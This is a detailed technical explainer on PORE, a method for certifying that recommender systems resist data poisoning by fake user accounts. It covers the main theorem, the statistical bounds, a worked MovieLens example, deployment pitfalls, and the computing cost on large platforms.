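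Order the wanted items so that $\underline{p}_{\mu_1}\ge\underline{p}_{\mu_2}\ge\dots\ge\underline{p}_{\mu_k}$. Let $\mathcal{T}(M',u)$ be the list that the ensemble gives to user *u* after an attack. Then Jia and colleagues prove that

$$\min_{M'\in\mathcal{L}(M,e)}|I_u\cap\mathcal{T}(M',u)|\ \ge\ r,$$

where *r* is the largest whole number *r*′ from 1 to min(*k*, N) that satisfies

$$\underline{p}^{*}_{\mu_{r'}}\;>\;\min\!\left(\ \min_{1\le c\le N-r'+1}\frac{N'\left(\overline{p}^{*}_{\mathcal{H}_c}+\sigma\right)}{c}\,,\ \ \overline{p}^{*}_{\nu_1}+\sigma\right).$$

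If no *r*′ satisfies it, *r* is 0. The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\underline{p}^{*}_{\mu_{r'}}$ is the lower bound for the *r*′-th wanted item. All stronger wanted items have bounds at least as high, so this is the one at risk.
- $\mathcal{H}_c$ is a set of *c* rivals. To find it, take the N − *r*′ + 1 rivals with the highest upper bounds and keep the *c* lowest of these.
- $\overline{p}^{*}_{\mathcal{H}_c}$ is the sum of the upper bounds in $\mathcal{H}_c$, divided by N′. The division explains why N′ reappears in front of the bracket. Apart from rounding, the fraction equals the shared limit $(S+N'\sigma)/c$.
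- $\nu_1$ is the only item in $\mathcal{H}_1$, the weakest rival that would have to catch up. The last term is its limit when it gets a vote in every new sample.
- σ is the gain that one item can make from samples containing both *u* and a fake user.
- The asterisks stand for rounding. An exact item probability is a whole number of samples divided by $\binom{n}{s}$, so the proof rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up to the nearest such fraction. With a denominator of more than 200 digits, this makes no practical difference.

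The inequality is strict because a tie might go against the wanted item. The theorem holds regardless of what the fake users rate or how the base algorithm works, because the proof already assumes that the attacker controls every vote a fake user could influence. It also covers fake users who rate items that are new to the system, since such an item starts with no votes and can gain at most σ.

The gain σ grows more than proportionally with the number of fake users. With samples of 200 on MovieLens-100k, σ is 0.057 for one fake user and 0.219 for three, nearly four times as large.

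### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Jia and colleagues derive the two limits using the Neyman-Pearson lemma rather than by counting votes. The lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, is a standard tool in proofs of this kind.

The lemma bounds how often a function that gives 1 or 0 for each outcome of a random draw can give 1 when the draw follows a distribution Y, if we know how often it gives 1 under another distribution, X. With the frequency under X fixed, the frequency under Y is lowest when the function gives 1 for the outcomes that are least likely under Y relative to X, and highest when it gives 1 for those that are most likely.

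In PORE, X is a random sample from the clean matrix and Y is one from the poisoned matrix. The function is 1 if the base recommender trained on the sample recommends a particular item to user *u*. A sample that contains *u* and no fake user is τ times as probable under Y as under X. A sample with a fake user is possible only under Y. A wanted item's frequency is therefore lowest when all its votes come from samples without fake users, which gives $\tau p_i$. A rival's frequency is highest when it keeps its old votes and also gets a vote from every new sample that contains *u*, which gives $\tau(p_j+\sigma)$. These limits are the same as those from the vote count.

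Jia and colleagues had to change the lemma in two ways. Their version sets aside the samples without user *u*, where the function has to be 0. It also handles several functions at once, one for each rival in a group. For any sample, at most N′ of these functions can be 1, so their sum divided by N′ lies between 0 and 1. This quotient behaves like a single function whose output is sometimes random, so the usual proof applies and gives the shared limit.

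The extension to several functions first appeared in *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022), which protects a system that assigns several labels to each image, such as all the objects in a photograph. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, has a base classifier name k′ labels for each copy, and keeps the labels with the most votes. Its certificate gives the minimum number of correct labels guaranteed to remain after an attacker alters the image by a limited amount, and its proof is also by contraposition. On VOC 2007 photographs, with one vote per copy, three final labels and an alteration of size 0.5, it guaranteed a precision of 31.3%, compared with 24.3% for an earlier certificate that could protect only one label at a time.

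MultiGuard needs the lemma more than PORE does because its noise is Gaussian, so the ratio between the two distributions varies from one noisy image to the next and simple counting is not enough. This variation also allowed Jia, Qu and Gong to improve the lower limits for correct labels by treating several labels together. Treating items together would not improve the limits in PORE, where every wanted item keeps exactly its old votes. The joint calculation would only show that the strongest wanted item in a group has at least the group's average, which is never more than that item's own lower limit.

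### Why the certificate for classifiers is not enough

Bagging is an old technique that trains copies of a model on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) had already shown that bagging protects classifiers, which assign one label to each input. The proof follows the same pattern. Poisoned examples can affect only the copies whose samples contain them, so if the winning label is far enough ahead, the attacker can't change the result.

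In their method, each base classifier trains on *k* examples, which the system draws one at a time from *n* training examples, so that the same example can come up twice. There are $n^k$ possible draws. If the attacker adds *r* examples, this becomes $(n+r)^k$, and every additional draw contains something from the attacker. The prediction is therefore safe if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than

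$$\left(1+\frac{r}{n}\right)^{k}-1 .$$

An attacker who alters existing examples needs fewer of them, since each altered example both removes honest votes and adds dishonest ones. The certificate also covers this case, and it works well for classifiers. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Jia, Cao and Gong drew 100 examples per sample and trained 1,000 base classifiers. They guaranteed 91.1% accuracy even if an attacker changed, deleted or added 100 training examples in any way. By their formula, this requires a lead of about 0.31, which is realistic because every base classifier votes on every image and the lead can be as large as 1.

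To apply this certificate to recommendation, Jia and colleagues treated each user as an input and each item as a label, so a base recommender could recommend only one item to each user. For each wanted item separately, they calculated how many fake users its lead over the strongest rival could withstand. They then counted the wanted items that could withstand *e* or more.

PORE did much better than the adapted bagging certificate on both MovieLens-100k and MovieLens-1M. On MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, PORE used 1,000 base recommenders, each trained on a sample of 5,000 users. It still produced non-trivial guarantees, while the adapted bagging certificate fell to 0 with a single fake user.

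This failure was inevitable, as a comparison of the leads that each method requires against one fake user shows.

| Data set and sample size | Largest possible item probability | Lead required by bagging | Lead required by PORE, each rival on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, *s* = 200 | 0.212 | 0.236 | 0.057 |
| MovieLens-1M, *s* = 500 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.0075 |

The lead that bagging requires is larger than the highest item probability that PORE's sampling allows, so a film could win every possible vote and still not get a certificate. This holds for every platform and sample size because $(1+1/n)^s-1$ is never smaller than *s*/*n*.

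PORE's advantage comes partly from its joint treatment of rivals, as Jia and colleagues say, and partly from leaving out samples that can't produce a vote. The bagging certificate counts every sample with a fake user as a vote for the attacker, even if the sample can't produce a vote because user *u* isn't in it. Leaving these samples out reduces the required lead on MovieLens-100k from 0.236 to 0.057, even without the joint treatment. With one fake user, this alone would be enough to certify some items. With three, σ is 0.219, which exceeds the ceiling of 0.212, so a proof that took rivals one at a time would again certify nothing.

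Jia, Cao and Gong proved that, under some conditions on the probabilities, nobody can certify a larger number of poisoned examples than the bagging certificate covers without assuming something about the base algorithm. We can make such assumptions about recommenders, because a base recommender gives no votes to users outside its sample and the final list contains more than one item.

A similar issue arises with classifiers. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) derives a tight certificate for plain bagging from the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It also examines BagFlip, which adds random noise to the sampled data. BagFlip's existing certificate holds even for base classifiers that use extra information about how the random process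 produced their data. BagFlip's classifiers don't use this information, so they may be more robust than the certificate guarantees.

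## Computing the certificate for one user

Theorem 1 uses bounds on the item probabilities, which a platform has to estimate from a sample of votes by T base recommenders. These estimates can be wrong, which can make the certificate wrong too, so the platform chooses in advance the maximum probability of error, α, that it will accept.

### The procedure

Jia and colleagues compute the certificates for all users in one run:

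1. Draw T random samples of *s* users from the rating matrix and train a base recommender on each.
2. For each genuine user, count how many of the T base recommenders recommend each item. Call this count $T_i$ for item *i*.
3. Turn the counts into bounds, with a lower bound for each wanted item and an upper bound for every other item.
4. For each number of fake users *e*, find the largest *r*′ that satisfies the inequality in Theorem 1.

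Only the first step is expensive, and all users share its results. The other three steps are bookkeeping.

### Turning votes into bounds

Suppose 400 of 100,000 base recommenders vote for a film. That fraction is 0.004, but the film's item probability might be 0.0035 or 0.0045. Since each base recommender trains on an independent random sample, the number of votes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100,000 tosses of a biased coin. Jia and colleagues therefore bound the item probability with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard method since 1934.

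Let *a* be the chance of error allowed for one bound. The lower bound for an item with *x* votes is the probability at which *x* or more votes would occur with chance *a*. The upper bound is the probability at which *x* or fewer votes would occur with chance *a*. Both are quantiles of the Beta distribution:

$$\underline{p}_i=\mathrm{Beta}(a;\,T_i,\,T-T_i+1),\qquad \overline{p}_j=\mathrm{Beta}(1-a;\,T_j+1,\,T-T_j).$$

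Here Beta(*q*; ·, ·) is the value below which the distribution has probability *q*. Jia and colleagues also print $T_j$ and $T-T_j+1$ in the upper bound. This must be a mistake, because an item with no votes would then have no upper bound. For an item with hundreds of votes, the two versions differ by about one vote.

Some other methods give narrower bounds, but their error rates are only approximate. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) rejects one of these because its confidence level can fall slightly below the stated one, which isn't acceptable in a proof. Clopper-Pearson's confidence level can instead be higher than stated, which makes its bounds wider than necessary. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) corrects this by adding a random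 number to the calculation, so that the error rate is exactly *a*. This helps image classifiers, where the winning label often has a probability close to 1. In PORE, it would improve a bound by no more than one extra vote would.

### Dividing the permitted error

One wrong bound can make a user's certificate wrong, and MovieLens-100k, with *n* = 943 users and *m* = 1,682 items, requires 1,586,126 bounds. Jia and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability α equally, giving each user α/*n* and each of that user's bounds α/(*nm*). With α = 0.001, the permitted error probability for each bound is about $6.3\times10^{-10}$.

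The probability that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is α. This holds even if the errors are related, as they are here, because all users share the same base recommenders and a vote for one film is a vote that another didn't get. If every bound is right, Theorem 1 guarantees a correct *r* for every user. The algorithm therefore returns an incorrect *r* for at least one user with probability at most α, which proves Theorem 2.

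Dividing α by more than a million loosens the bounds only slightly. For a film with 6,500 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound is 0.0626 if the whole α of 0.001 goes to that one bound, and 0.0604 after the division. If *a* is the part of α given to one bound, the margin of error grows roughly with the square root of log(1/*a*), so making *a* 1.6 million times smaller only doubles the margin. This also explains why Jia and colleagues found that their certified precision, recall and F1 barely change with α once it is small.

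The 0.1% is the maximum chance that a run produces any wrong certificates, not the share of users with wrong certificates or the rate at which attacks succeed. The same bounds apply to every value of *e*, so a platform can compute *r* for any number of fake users without adding to this risk. Each new training run does add risk. If a platform runs the procedure weekly with α = 0.001, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in a year can be as high as 5.2%.

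One way to exceed the error budget α by accident is to train more base recommenders after a disappointing result and compute the bounds again. Voráček points out that the first calculation has already used the whole budget. He proposes confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the bounds are recomputed. One version recomputes them only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, $2^k$, and allots α/(*k*(*k*+1)) of the budget to each calculation. If PORE used this schedule, the margins at 131,072 base recommenders would be about 14% wider than with a single calculation.

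When the wanted items are test items, they are fixed before the vote, so each item needs only one bound. If the platform instead certifies its current list, the votes determine which items need a lower bound and which need an upper one. To be safe, the platform should then allow for both bounds on every item, which halves *a*. For the film with 6,500 votes, this lowers the bound by less than 0.0001.

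### A worked user

This example applies Jia and colleagues' default settings (*s* = 200, T = 100,000, N′ = 1, N = 10 and α = 0.001) to an invented user of MovieLens-100k. The user is in about 21,200 of the samples, and each of these produces one vote because N′ = 1. Four wanted films and ten rivals get most of the votes, and no other film gets more than 200.

| Wanted films | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
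|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 6,500 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Lower bound | 0.0604 | 0.0268 | 0.0100 | 0.0029 |

| Rivals | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 1,500 | 1,200 | 900 | 700 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 250 | 200 |
| Upper bound | 0.0175 | 0.0142 | 0.0109 | 0.0087 | 0.0076 | 0.0065 | 0.0053 | 0.0042 | 0.0036 | 0.0030 |

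Without an attack, the first three wanted films are in the list and the fourth ties with a rival for the last place. Relative to a film's share, the bounds are tighter for films with more votes. The lower bound for the strongest wanted film is 7% below its share, while the upper bound for the weakest rival is 50% above its share.

Ten rival films would have to match the strongest wanted film, or nine would have to match the second strongest. The wanted film's lower bound must exceed the limits below, which are the right-hand side of Theorem 1's inequality.

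| Fake users | σ | Limit for *r*′ = 1 (lower bound 0.0604) | Limit for *r*′ = 2 (lower bound 0.0268) | Certified *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0567 | 0.0133 | 0.0147 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1285 | 0.0210 | 0.0230 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2194 | 0.0301 | 0.0331 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3343 | 0.0416 | 0.0459 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4797 | 0.0561 | 0.0620 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.6635 | 0.0745 | 0.0825 | 0 |

A third wanted film is out of reach even with one fake user, because its lower bound is 0.0100 and the limit is 0.0163. The guarantee drops from two films to one at three fake users. The upper bounds of the nine strongest rivals add up to 0.0786, so the limit is

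$$\frac{0.0786+0.2194}{9}=0.0331>0.0268 .$$

It drops to zero at six fake users, where all ten rivals together could overtake even the strongest film:

$$\frac{0.0816+0.6635}{10}=0.0745>0.0604 .$$

Using the plain vote shares instead of the bounds would give the same six values of *r*, so with 100,000 base recommenders, statistical uncertainty does not weaken this user's guarantee. The guarantee runs out because σ grows so fast.

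The algorithm finds the largest *r*′ that satisfies the inequality by binary search, halving the range at each step. This works because the wanted film at risk gets weaker and fewer rivals have to catch up as *r*′ rises, so once the inequality fails, it fails for all higher values. For this user and one fake user, the search tries *r*′ = 3, which fails, then *r*′ = 2, which holds, and stops. The printed pseudocode has a small flaw in its final step, which retests the last value tried instead of testing the lowest value still possible. With three fake users, it would try 3 and 2, which both fail, and return 0 although 1 is correct. The error is on the safe side, but an implementation based on the printed version needs to correct it.

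### Why T must be large

An item that gets no votes still has an upper bound above zero, because it may have a small probability and have received no votes by chance. The bound is $1-a^{1/T}$. With 100,000 base recommenders it is 0.0002, which is negligible. With 1,000 it is 0.021, nearly as high as the 0.0268 for the second wanted film above.

The effect on the certificate is drastic. Suppose the invented user's films keep the same vote shares but the platform trains fewer base recommenders.

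| Base recommenders | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 | *e* = 3 | *e* = 4 | *e* = 5 | *e* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 base recommenders, the strongest film has 65 votes and a lower bound of 0.028. The tenth rival has two votes, yet its upper bound is 0.027, and the other nine rivals have higher upper bounds. Adding a tenth of σ for a single fake user raises the limit above 0.032, so the platform can't certify even the strongest film, which has more than four times as many votes as any rival.

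The recommendations themselves don't need so many base recommenders, but training more of them gives stronger evidence that the recommendations are robust. Jia and colleagues found that precision without an attack was similar for all the values of T they tried, while certified precision rose with T.

Voráček describes 100,000 samples and α = 0.001 as standard practice for image classifiers too. Each of those samples requires running a trained classifier on a noisy copy of the image, whereas PORE must train another recommender for each sample.

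### The ideal vote and the real one

Even a correctly computed certificate may not apply to the deployed system. Theorem 1 describes an ensemble that ranks items by their exact probabilities, but the deployed system ranks them by the votes of T base recommenders, both before and after an attack. Theorem 2 bounds the error in computing *r*, but not the probability that the ranking by votes differs from the exact ranking.

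With 100,000 base recommenders, this gap is usually small. If five fake users attack the invented user as effectively as the proof allows, the strongest wanted film would still average about 1,980 votes, against about 1,660 for each of ten rivals. Each count varies randomly by only about 40 votes. But a platform might certify with 100,000 base recommenders and then use 1,000 for its daily retraining, since ordinary accuracy is just as good. The same film would then average about 20 votes against 17, and chance could occasionally push it out of the recommended list.

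The bagging method for classifiers by Jia, Cao and Gong abstains when the bounds for the two leading labels overlap, whereas PORE always fills all N places, including the tied tenth place in the example. A platform can check how much close votes affect the list by training twice on the same ratings with different random samples and comparing the results. It should also draw new samples after the ratings have come in, because an attacker who could predict which rows a sample will contain could exploit this, and the votes would no longer behave like a random sample.

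### When the matrix is already poisoned

Jia and colleagues' algorithm requires a clean rating matrix. If the matrix already contains fake users, the platform may want to know how much of its current list would stay the same without them. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case because it applies to adding unknown rows to a clean matrix, not removing them from a poisoned one.

The platform would therefore have to bound how many of its existing rows are fake and how many of the wanted items' present votes could come from samples with those rows. It can derive the second bound from the first by counting samples. If one of the 943 accounts is fake, it shares a sample with a given user with probability (200/943) × (199/942), or in about 4,480 of 100,000 samples. At worst, all those votes went to a wanted film. The invented user's second film, with 3,000 votes, might then have no genuine support. The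 first film would keep at least 2,020 votes, more than any rival has, so it would certainly be in the clean list. Leaving sampling error aside, this guarantees one film, while the ordinary certificate guarantees two for one added account.

Jia, Cao and Gong proved the equivalent result for classifiers. If an attack only deletes *r* of *n* training examples, the prediction is safe when the winning label leads by more than $1-(1-r/n)^k$, where *k* is the sample size. The same formula applies when a platform imagines deleting the unknown fake users already in its data. If those users can also change their ratings, the bound must instead cover both the votes they supply now and the votes they could supply later.

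This fault would not show in the certificate, since a film promoted by fake users can have a high and stable vote count. However, the platform knows which users were in each sample, so it can check whether an item's vote count falls sharply when it leaves out the samples that contain a suspected account. A large group of fakes would weaken this test, because most of the remaining samples would still contain other members of the group.

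### Accounts that keep arriving

Suppose an attacker adds two fake users every week, and the platform retrains each week and issues new certificates for *e* = 2. Each certificate may be correct relative to that week's matrix, but after three weeks there are six fake users, and the example user's original certificate guarantees nothing for six. The platform therefore has to count fake users from the last matrix it trusts, even if it has retrained since.

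Wang and Feizi (2023) argue in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that platforms often have no real limit on the number of fakes, because one attacker can pose as many users. They propose limiting how long ago the attack began instead. An attacker can post any amount of data but can't backdate it, so an attack that began three months ago can't have affected older data. Their method trains one classifier per period on recent data only and takes a majority vote among the latest *k*. An attack that started τ periods ago can influence at most the last τ classifiers, no matter how much data it added. If the winning label leads by more than τ votes among the older classifiers, the attack can't change the prediction.

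Wang and Feizi built this method for classifiers and tested it on news headlines. It doesn't carry over directly to PORE, where a base recommender serves only the users it trained on. If a platform grouped users by registration date, each user would get votes from only one group's recommender. If it grouped ratings by date instead, a user who rated nothing in a given month would get no votes from that month's recommender.

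Genuine new users also count toward the certificate's limit of *e* added rows, because the definition doesn't distinguish them from fake ones. If five genuine users join after certification, a certificate for *e* = 5 still holds, but it doesn't cover any additional fake users. The new users have no certificate themselves because they weren't in the matrix. Certifying them requires a new matrix that includes all the other new accounts, which the platform may not be able to confirm are genuine. Existing users who rate another film are a bigger problem, since the definition keeps their rows fixed. One changed row can affect every sample that contains it, and therefore other users' votes too.

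The platform can easily detect these faults by keeping a copy of the certified matrix and comparing it with the current one before each retraining. If there are more than *e* new rows or any old row has changed, the certificate no longer covers the system. On a busy platform, that could happen within minutes. The published certificates for MovieLens don't have this problem because the dataset is fixed.

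### Filters and re-ranking

Platforms usually change the list of vote winners before showing it, removing items that are out of stock or unsuitable and sometimes reordering the rest. If the platform removes a fixed list of blocked items before choosing the top N, the proof still works on the remaining items. If it removes them afterwards and leaves gaps, it has to reduce *r* by the number of wanted items it removed. Reordering the same N items doesn't affect the certificate, because the certificate doesn't cover their order.

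The proof does not cover filters that depend on ratings, because it accounts for fake users' influence only on the base recommenders. If the platform drops films with a low average score, for example, fake users can give a wanted film enough bad ratings to remove it after it has won the vote.

The same happens with a common two-stage design, in which one system selects 50 candidates and another, trained on all the ratings, picks the ten to display. Suppose the vote guarantees *r* wanted items among the 50. An attacker who controls the second stage can fill the list first with the unwanted candidates, which number at most 50 − *r*. Only *r* − 40 wanted items are then certain to appear, or none if *r* is 40 or less. To certify the displayed list, the platform would have to train the second stage inside each base recommender, on the same sample of users, and hold the vote last. The platform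 could measure how often later stages replace items that the certificate was supposed to cover by comparing each displayed list with the ten vote winners.

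## Choosing the settings, and what they cost in accuracy and computing

A platform using PORE has to choose five settings, which are the sample size *s*, the number N′ of items each base recommender recommends, the list length N, the number T of base recommenders and the permitted error α. Jia and colleagues varied each setting on MovieLens-100k and MovieLens-1M while keeping the other four at their defaults, with item-based recommendation as the base algorithm. They plotted the certified results as curves and described the trends in words, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

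### Sample size

With few fake users, larger samples gave higher certified precision, recall and F1, but these values fell faster as the number of fakes grew. Jia and colleagues explain that a larger sample is more likely to include a fake user. Theorem 1 quantifies this effect. For MovieLens-100k with N′ = 1, the table shows how many votes the attacker can add for every 100 that a genuine user's list had before the attack.

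| Sample size | 1 fake user | 3 fake users | 10 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 17 | 70 |
| 100 | 12 | 39 | 201 |
| 200 | 27 | 103 | 957 |
| 300 | 46 | 213 | 4,333 |

The higher start is harder to explain, because the attacker gains more from larger samples even with one fake user. With samples of 200, the invented user in the worked example was guaranteed two films against up to two fake users and one against up to five. If samples of 50 split this user's votes among the films in the same proportions, the theorem would guarantee two films against up to eight fake users and one against up to 21. By the formula alone, small samples would therefore be better whatever the number of fake users.

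The votes must get worse as the samples shrink. An average MovieLens-100k user has about 80 training ratings, so 50 users supply about 4,000 ratings for 1,682 films, or 2.4 per film, whereas 200 users supply about 9.5 per film. With only 2.4 ratings per film, the measured similarity between two films depends largely on chance. The base recommenders disagree more, and a user's votes scatter over more films. The right films therefore have smaller leads, though the ensemble may still rank them highest, which would fit the finding that accuracy without an attack was similar for all the sample sizes tested.

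Small samples also produce fewer votes per user, about 5,300 instead of 21,200 when T is 100,000, so the bounds are looser relative to the votes. If the item probabilities were known exactly, samples of 50 would protect a third film for the invented user against one fake user, but the bounds from 100,000 base recommenders are too loose to prove it.

A platform defending against one or two fake accounts should therefore use larger samples than one defending against ten. Allowing the same user to appear more than once in a sample seems to matter little. Jia and colleagues got about the same certified results on MovieLens-100k with and without repeats.

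### How many items to name, and how many to show

With a smaller N′, the certified values started lower but lasted longer as the number of fake users grew. Accuracy without an attack was again similar.

To see why they start lower, suppose for some MovieLens-100k user, every base recommender ranks the same two wanted films first and second. With N′ = 1, the second film never gets a vote and can't have a certificate. With N′ = 2, both films get 21,200 votes from 100,000 samples, the most any film can get. A single fake user could raise nine rivals from zero to only about 1,260 votes each, so both films are safe.

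The tail is longer with N′ = 1 because fake users can add fewer votes. At that setting, five fake users create enough new samples to add about 48,000 votes, or 4,800 for each of the ten rivals needed to push out the strongest film. With N′ = 5, they can add 24,000 per rival, while the strongest film still can't have more than 21,200. Raising N′ gives more wanted films a vote but doesn't raise the maximum for any one of them. Jia and colleagues preferred the longer tail and set N′ to 1.

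Lists with a smaller length N had higher precision without an attack, since they contain only the films with the most votes, but their certified precision fell faster as fake users were added. To remove the strongest wanted film from a list of N, the attacker has to lift N rivals above it, so a short list requires lifting fewer. The invented user's strongest film is safe against up to three fake users when the list has five films, five when it has ten, and seven when it has twenty. That one film gives a certified precision of 0.20 in the list of five but only 0.05 in the list of twenty. Certified recall rose with N, as expected when each user gets more recommendations. It also fell faster for short lists, which made certified F1 fall faster too.

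A platform can try different values of N without retraining, because the votes and their bounds stay the same. It can also try several values of N′ after a single training run if it stores, say, the top five items from each base recommender. Changing the sample size requires retraining every base recommender. Each new N′ or sample size also needs its own bounds, so a platform that plans to try five sample sizes and keep the best should divide α by five at the start.

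### More base recommenders or more permitted error

Certified values rose with both T and α. But raising α, the allowed error, from 0.1% to 1% narrows the margins on MovieLens-100k by only about 6%. Training 14% more base recommenders would do the same, so a platform might as well keep α small.

Small values of T can give better guarantees than the earlier calculation with 1,000 base recommenders suggested. The upper bounds of many rivals with few votes add up to far more than the rivals' total probability could be, so Jia and colleagues limit the sum to N′ minus the lower bounds of the wanted items. This limit could be tighter, because a user is in only a share *s*/*n* of the samples, and the probabilities of all items together therefore can't exceed N′*s*/*n*. At the default setting for MovieLens-100k, this is 0.212 instead of 1. If N′*s*/*n* replaced N′, 1,000 base recommenders would be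 enough to guarantee the invented user one film against one fake user, while the original calculation guarantees none. The change takes one line of code and no extra training.

### Accuracy when nobody attacks

Training on a fraction of the users might make recommendations worse. Jia and colleagues compared their ensembles with single models trained on the whole rating matrix, using lists of ten recommendations and no fake users.

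| Data set | Algorithm | Precision, single model | Precision, ensemble | Recall, single model | Recall, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | Item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 0.178 |
| MovieLens-100k | BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.182 | 0.173 |
| MovieLens-1M | Item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 | 0.118 | 0.119 |

The difference is tiny in most rows. The largest loss is about 5%, in recall for BPR on MovieLens-100k, and the largest gain is about 12%, in precision for BPR on MovieLens-1M. The gain may have little to do with robustness, because averaging over many models often helps when a single model depends on its random starting values, as BPR does. An ordinary ensemble trained on all the data might have gained as much or more. The table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs, so the smaller differences could be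 noise.

The ensemble may give worse recommendations to users with few ratings. In the row for BPR on MovieLens-100k, average precision rose slightly while average recall fell. Every hit in a list of ten adds the same amount to precision, but a hit adds more to recall if the user has few test items. Precision can therefore rise while recall falls only if the ensemble lost hits among users with few ratings and gained them among users with many. The shift is small, but a platform that looked only at overall averages wouldn't see that its newer users were getting worse lists.

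The accuracy figures and the main certificates also come from different systems. Jia and colleagues used samples of 300 users on MovieLens-100k and 1,000 on MovieLens-1M for the accuracy table, but their defaults for the certificates are 200 and 500. They found that accuracy hardly depended on sample size, so the table is probably a fair guide to the default systems too. The default certificates, however, don't apply to the systems in the table. With samples of 300, one fake user can add 46 votes per 100, compared with 27 for samples of 200, so the certificates decline faster.

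### What the training costs

The certificate is cheap in accuracy but expensive in computing. If the cost of training is proportional to the number of rows, then T base recommenders with *s* users each cost as much as

$$\frac{T\,s}{n}$$

trainings on the full matrix. At the default settings this comes to about 21,200 full trainings for MovieLens-100k and 8,300 for MovieLens-1M. The assumption is reasonable for these data sets, since Jia and colleagues measured training times that rose linearly with both *s* and T. Item-based ensembles took less time than BPR ensembles, because the base algorithm is faster.

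The same expression gives the average number of samples that contain a particular user, which is also the average number of votes that user gets when N′ = 1. Each vote per user therefore takes as much computing as one full training, whatever the sample size. Halving *s* halves the computing needed to train each base recommender, but a platform then needs twice as many of them to give every user the same number of votes.

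Training time depends on the model. In *Try Before You Evolve* (2026), one retraining of SASRec, the neural model that predicts a user's next choice, took about 11 minutes on a single NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, 8,300 full trainings would take the GPU 63 days. The base recommenders can be trained independently, so a thousand such GPUs could finish in an hour and a half, although the total GPU time would be the same.

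Computing demands already limited what Jia and colleagues could do on MovieLens-10M, which has 69,878 users and 10,677 films. Each sample of 5,000 users held about 537,000 training ratings, compared with 62,000 on MovieLens-1M, so each base recommender took more computation to train. They therefore trained 1,000 base recommenders instead of 100,000, which is equivalent to training on the full dataset 72 times instead of about 7,200.

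It also means that the average user got only 72 votes. A film with no votes then has an upper bound of 0.027, and the highest possible item probability is 0.072. Under the published formula, a wanted film needs about 70 votes to be safe from a single fake user, so nearly all of the user's base recommenders have to agree on it. Jia and colleagues still obtained guarantees above zero, presumably from users with one such film. The tighter limit on the rivals' total would have lowered the requirement to about 33 votes. The run shows that the method can work on ten million ratings, but it is a poor test of how strong the certificates could be at that scale.

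### On a large platform

Commercial systems are far bigger than MovieLens-10M, and companies keep retraining them. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* that Meta trains its models continuously because recommendations get worse as users' behaviour changes. Its largest advertising models use thousands of GPUs and learn from tens of billions of examples a day.

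One of the jobs Ding and colleagues measured ran for 151.5 minutes on 128 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and 90 of those minutes were spent training on new data. If certifying a model of this kind took 8,300 times as much computing as that training, the ratio for MovieLens-1M, it would keep the 128 GPUs busy for about 517 days. Even 2,000 GPUs, the largest cluster on which they tested a model, would need 33 days, assuming perfect scaling, and the certified rating matrix would then be a month out of date.

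Counting examples instead of hours leads to a similar conclusion. *LLaTTE* (2026), a study of larger advertising models, used 30 billion examples to train each model. Going through them 8,300 times would mean processing about 250 trillion examples, which would take more than 20 years at 30 billion a day.

The estimate in GPU hours leaves out the time needed to start a job. In the example from Meta, scheduling, initialisation and compilation took 51 minutes. A base recommender with 8% of the users would need only about seven and a half minutes of training, so startup would take up most of the GPU time, and the total would no longer be proportional to the number of rows. Ding and colleagues greatly reduced this overhead, cutting compilation on a scaled-down model from 2,050 seconds to 254, partly by packaging compiled code for reuse in later runs. PORE could do the same, since compiled code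 doesn't depend on what anyone rated.

Most other ways of sharing work would break the proof. *DIET* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that retraining on the full history already takes too much computation on large platforms when engineers only want to compare model designs. Its method replaces the history with a synthetic data set 1–2% of the original size, which reduces the computation for such comparisons by a factor of up to 60. But it builds the synthetic data using a model trained on every user's interactions. If PORE trained its base recommenders on samples of this data, a fake user could have influenced every one of them. To prevent this, the platform would have to build a separate synthetic data set for each sample of users, which would cancel much of the reduction in computation.

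Continual training causes the same difficulty. Large platforms usually update yesterday's model with today's data, as Zhang and colleagues describe. If a base recommender starts from a shared model, any influence fake users had on that model carries over, even if the recommender's own sample contains no fake users. The platform could instead keep 100,000 separate models and update each one only with new ratings from the users in its sample. That would avoid retraining on old data, but the platform would need a rule for adding new accounts to existing samples, and Theorem 1 assumes a fresh random sample of fixed size.

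Storing so many models is also a problem. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues, 2025) cites tables of learned vectors at Meta with 675 billion to 13 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, 100,000 copies of the smallest would need 135 petabytes. If the platform retrains from scratch, it can delete each model after counting its votes. On MovieLens-1M, the whole ensemble then reduces to 50 million votes, and the platform serves a user by looking up a finished list.

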